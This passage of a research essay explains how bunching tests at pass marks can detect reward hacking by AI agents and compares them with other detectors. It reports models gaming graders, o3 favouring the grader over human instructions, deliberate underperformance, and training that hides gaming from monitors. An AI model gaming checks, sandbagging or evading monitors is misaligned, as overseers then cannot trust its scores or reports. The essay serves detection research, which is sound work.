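A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if z is at least 1.96. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching that, the researcher needs an expected z about 0.84 higher, or 2.8. Setting g√n equal to 2.8 gives

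n = 7.84 / g²

Only runs near the line count towards n. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, 4 per cent of them fall within two points of the pass mark. If they instead follow a bell curve centred on the pass mark with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16 per cent do. The choice of task therefore makes a large difference to the cost:

| Share of near misses moved | Runs needed near the line | Total runs, scores spread evenly | Total runs, scores centred on the pass mark |
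|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 71 | 1,800 | 440 |
| 10% | 784 | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| 5% | 3,136 | 78,400 | 19,600 |

At the rate of bunching found in New York, about 40 exam papers near a pass mark would have been enough to detect it. A test for a 10 per cent effect would take fewer runs than Gunsilius and colleagues' placebo studies did, so a well-funded group could afford it, though perhaps not on tasks that take an agent hours. Researchers who can't generate more cases may have almost none near the threshold. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) ran a caliper test on published estimates and found only three in the standard window around the main significance threshold.

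These figures hold only if scores are equally common just above and just below the pass mark. Suppose instead that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 70. Higher scores are then more common throughout the window, so about 55 per cent of the runs within two points of the pass mark will be above it even without any gaming. If scores were evenly spread, a model that moved 10 per cent of its near misses above the pass mark would produce the same split. Adding more runs doesn't help, because it makes the false result more statistically significant. The researcher has to narrow the window or allow for the slope of the score distribution.

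Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, offers a test that compares distances instead of counts. It takes the q nearest scores on each side of the line and calculates

T = a / (a + b)

where a is the distance from the line to the qth score below it and b is the distance to the qth score above it. If the 30th score below is 3 points away and the 30th above is only 1.5 points away, T is 0.67. Without a jump, T would fall between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95 per cent of samples, so this result would be significant. The test makes fuller use of a small sample than counting does, but it assumes that scores can take any value, which suits running times better than numbers of checks passed.

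The choice of window still matters. Firmin's rule for choosing q kept the false alarm rate close to 5 per cent in most simulations, but with one particularly awkward distribution, the test detected a nonexistent jump 61.6 per cent of the time.

Assigning pass marks at random removes the problem of the slope, since the slope affects both groups equally. Comparing two groups adds noise, so the experiment needs about twice as many runs in total if scores are equally common around the two pass marks and the researcher combines the results from both.

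Runs of the same task also tend to be similar, so 784 runs provide less information than 784 independent observations. If each task contributes 20 runs near the line and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number of runs rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Using both pass marks within every task cancels much of this effect.

Some tasks set several pass marks at once, such as one for accuracy and one for speed. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the density test to such cases, including one in which seven scores determined the outcome. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (2025) estimates how the size of a jump depends on other variables, so a researcher could use it to test, in a single analysis, whether the jump is larger for some models and whether it grows during training.

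### Spikes, steps and piles at the maximum

Scores bunch just above a line only if there is a reason not to go further. Someone who sells a parcel for $700 instead of $799 gives up $99, and a carmaker has to pay for each improvement in fuel economy. An AI agent may have a similar reason to stop if further work uses up limited time or tokens. It may also treat the pass mark as good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as behaviour that changes once an outcome is within an acceptable range.

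Without such a reason, gaming leaves a different pattern. Take an invented model whose 1,350 runs would be spread evenly from 40 to 100 if the pass mark of 70 had no effect. Each two-point band would contain 45 runs, and half of all runs would pass. The table shows what would happen to some of the bands:

| | 66–68 | 68–70 | 70–72 | 72–74 | 98–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pass mark has no effect | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
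| The model aims just above the pass mark | 45 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Training makes every pass twice as likely relative to every failure | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A third of runs use a trick that earns full marks | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 480 |

The third row comes from a standard result about training. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, consider a developer who wants high rewards but also wants the model to stay close to its original behaviour. The ideal compromise is

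new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(λ × reward)

where λ sets how much weight the reward gets. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every passing answer is multiplied by the same factor, whether it scored 71 or 99. The distribution then has a step at the pass mark and no spike. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows that a jump can arise although the model never tries to land near the line. If the reward rises smoothly with the score, the formula shifts the whole distribution upwards and there is no jump anywhere.

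The second and third rows both have 60 runs just above the line and 30 just below, so comparing those two bands gives the same z of 3.2. Only the bands further away distinguish a spike from a step. With a spike, the counts there return to 45, while with a step they stay at 60 above the line and 30 below.

Selection can also reward errors without producing a jump. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied a procedure that generates many candidate actions for a robot and carries out the one with the highest predicted score. With more candidates, the chosen action was more likely to be one whose predicted score was too high. Choosing the highest score favours overestimates, even if none of the candidates is an attempt to fool the scorer.

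In the table's last row, the runs that use the trick get the maximum score, as Codex's lookup table nearly did, so a test at 70 would find no bunching. A task scored only as pass or fail has no running variable, but a researcher can sometimes recover one by counting how many of the individual checks each run passed.

A researcher can separate the effects of past training from aiming within a run by stopping training and varying only the pass mark stated in the model's instructions. Suppose the model was trained with a pass mark of 70, and its instructions now state 70 in some runs, 80 in others and no mark in the rest. Bunching left over from training should stay at 70 in all three groups, but if the model is aiming, the bunching should follow the stated mark. In New York, the conversion charts served a similar purpose by showing who had the information needed to aim.

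Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model to aim to satisfy whatever is grading it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research told the model o3 what its users, its developers and the grading algorithm preferred. When the human instructions and the grader conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, and more strongly as training progressed. The experiment did not involve a numerical threshold, so it doesn't show that o3 would bunch at one.

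### Bunches without gaming

Bunching can have legitimate causes. Using the standard density test, which he developed, McCrary found no jump at the winning line in elections to the US House of Representatives, but he did find one in roll-call votes within the House. Party leaders can count their supporters before a bill comes to a vote, and a bill that narrowly passes after such a count isn't fraudulent.

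An AI agent's scores will also bunch if it stops when it reaches a stated target. Suppose a user asks for a score of at least 70, and the agent honestly improves its program by up to three points a round until it reaches 70. Every successful run will finish between 70 and 73. The bunching shows that the target affected the agent's behaviour, but the agent did what the user asked.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of bunching. One stage of its optimisation stopped when the average score reached 0.60, and in every run with the model Opus, all 32 validation tasks scored exactly 0.60. Scores were assigned in tiers, one of which was 0.60, so the results could hardly have been spread smoothly around the threshold. The same results earned no credit on the underlying measure of whether the agents used information well. A researcher could misread the bunching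 as evidence that the system was aiming for 0.60, or misread reaching the target as evidence of success.

Retries can produce an even larger jump. Suppose a model passes half of the time, may try up to three times, and submits the first attempt that passes. It fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens in one case out of eight. In the invented model above, each band just above 70 would then contain seven times as many final scores as each band below it, although every attempt was honest. Dee and colleagues avoided this problem by using only each student's first attempt at an exam. (Including the later attempts barely changed their results.)

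Rounding is easier to overlook. If a program faces 40 equally weighted checks, its possible scores near the line are 67.5, 70 and 72.5. A band from 70 up to 72 contains one possible score and a band from 68 up to 70 contains none, so every run in the window will fall on the favourable side. The Regents exams had a milder version of this problem. On one biology paper, two point totals converted to a final score of 77, which 1,820 students received, compared with 915 for 76 and 917 for 78. Dee and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the number of students at each score by the number of point totals that produced it. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) reviews tests designed for scores with few possible values.

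Small inconsistencies in grading can also matter. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), two parts of the same system rounded differently, so a few results close to a boundary fell into different grades.

Researchers can also create a false alarm if they keep adding runs until the result is significant. Gunsilius and colleagues similarly warn about adding replays until a corrected p-value falls below 0.05. The usual calculations assume a fixed number of runs, so anyone who wants the option to stop early has to use methods that remain valid however often they check the data.

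### Gaming without a bunch

Finding no bunching is weak evidence that a model is honest. Tricks that earn full marks don't cause bunching at the pass mark, and a test with 784 runs near the pass mark will usually fail to detect a model that moves only 2 or 3 per cent of its near misses over the mark.

A bunching test also misses failed attempts at gaming, because it counts only the cases that end up on the favourable side. It would therefore overlook much of the gaming reported in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, which gives rates for four models on a set of 108 tasks, separately for passes, partial passes and failures. Three of the models gamed more often when they failed than when they passed. For GPT-Sol, reviewers found gaming in 22 of 38 failed tasks and 10 of 21 passed ones. The exception was Sonnet, which gamed most often among its passes, at 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent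 of its failures, though the 20 per cent represents only three tasks out of 15.

Models have sometimes underperformed on purpose when told that a high score would have bad consequences. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) and earlier work examine this problem.

The test would also lose its value if developers trained models to avoid bunching. A developer who penalised every score just above a pass mark might get a smooth histogram without reducing the gaming. Rogero describes the same danger in training against monitors that read a model's reasoning, and Google's accidental penalty had a similar result. It would be safer to keep the test's results out of training.

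### Comparison with other detectors

Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 are designed to identify individual cases of reward hacking. Researchers usually report the accuracy of these methods as an F1 score or an AUC. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags, and is 1 when both are perfect. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest case, so guessing gives 0.5.

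| Method | What it needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort (TRACE) | Written reasoning that researchers can cut short, the reward, and the model from before training | F1 near 1.0 in maths and about 0.6 in coding |
| Gradient fingerprints (GRIFT) | The model's weights, its written reasoning, and 16 inspected examples from each of two groups | F1 around 0.8 in coding and logic |
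| Small classifier | Thousands of labelled runs, including the agent's reasoning | AUC of 0.95; catches 83% of hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs |
| Bunching test | A finely graded score, a known threshold, and many runs near it | None yet |

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method that relies on the idea that cheating takes less effort than solving the problem. The researchers cut off a model's written reasoning at different points, force it to answer, and measure how often the answer earns the reward. In one experiment, the correct answer was disguised as the problem's identification number. A model that had learned to copy this number could answer after very little reasoning, even if its full explanation looked sound. Software that read the whole explanation reached an F1 score of only about 0.7 on the same maths problems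 and below 0.1 in coding. But TRACE can't assess a model that writes no reasoning, so the researchers left one of their models out of a coding comparison.

GRIFT uses the model's internals instead. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely. They compress the result into a short list of numbers and sort the answers into two groups. Someone then inspects 16 typical examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks. In the paper's tests, TRACE reached an F1 of about 0.6 in coding and logic. GRIFT becomes less accurate once more than 90 per cent of answers are hacks, because the sorting method tends to produce groups of similar size.

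Two more methods use a model's internal activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) estimates the probability of hacking at each token and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5. *U-Space* (2026) searches the model's internal state for words associated with cheating. The researchers supplied the dishonest answers, so the model never cheated on its own. The method also misses cheats that don't look strange.

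The small classifier is the cheapest of these methods. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained it on a laptop and estimated that it costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run as asking a leading language model to judge. Its performance depends heavily on what the agent writes about its own work. The AUC fell to 0.62 when Belenky and colleagues removed that text, and a version trained only on commands and their output reached 0.76. The hacks in their data came from agents told to hack, and may differ from hacks that agents choose themselves.

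A bunching test doesn't require the model's weights, its reasoning or labeled examples. A customer or regulator with enough scores could look for a jump at the pass mark, although they would need control over the runs to move the mark. The test also gives an estimate of how many runs had their scores moved past the threshold, which is hard to get from a detector whose error rates in ordinary use are unknown. It can't identify those runs, and it detects only gaming that leaves scores just past a threshold.

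Another method also uses only scores but needs no threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' general ability twice, once from benchmarks whose results leading AI companies publish and once from other benchmarks. Models that companies had tuned for the published benchmarks should get a higher first estimate. The study found no statistically significant difference, but it tested for gaming by developers across whole benchmarks, not by a model within a task.

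Combining a bunching test with a detector would probably work better than using either alone. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce that found severe cheating in nearly 2 per cent of real coding sessions. If 200 of 10,000 runs were hacks, the small classifier would catch about 166 of them but also flag 490 honest runs, so only a quarter of its flags would be correct. In the invented case, 15 of the 60 runs just above the pass mark had moved there. If all 15 were hacks and the classifier were equally accurate on these 60 runs, it would catch about 12 hacks and wrongly flag two of the other 45 runs, so six out of seven flags would be correct. A reviewer could then read the 14 flagged runs in full.
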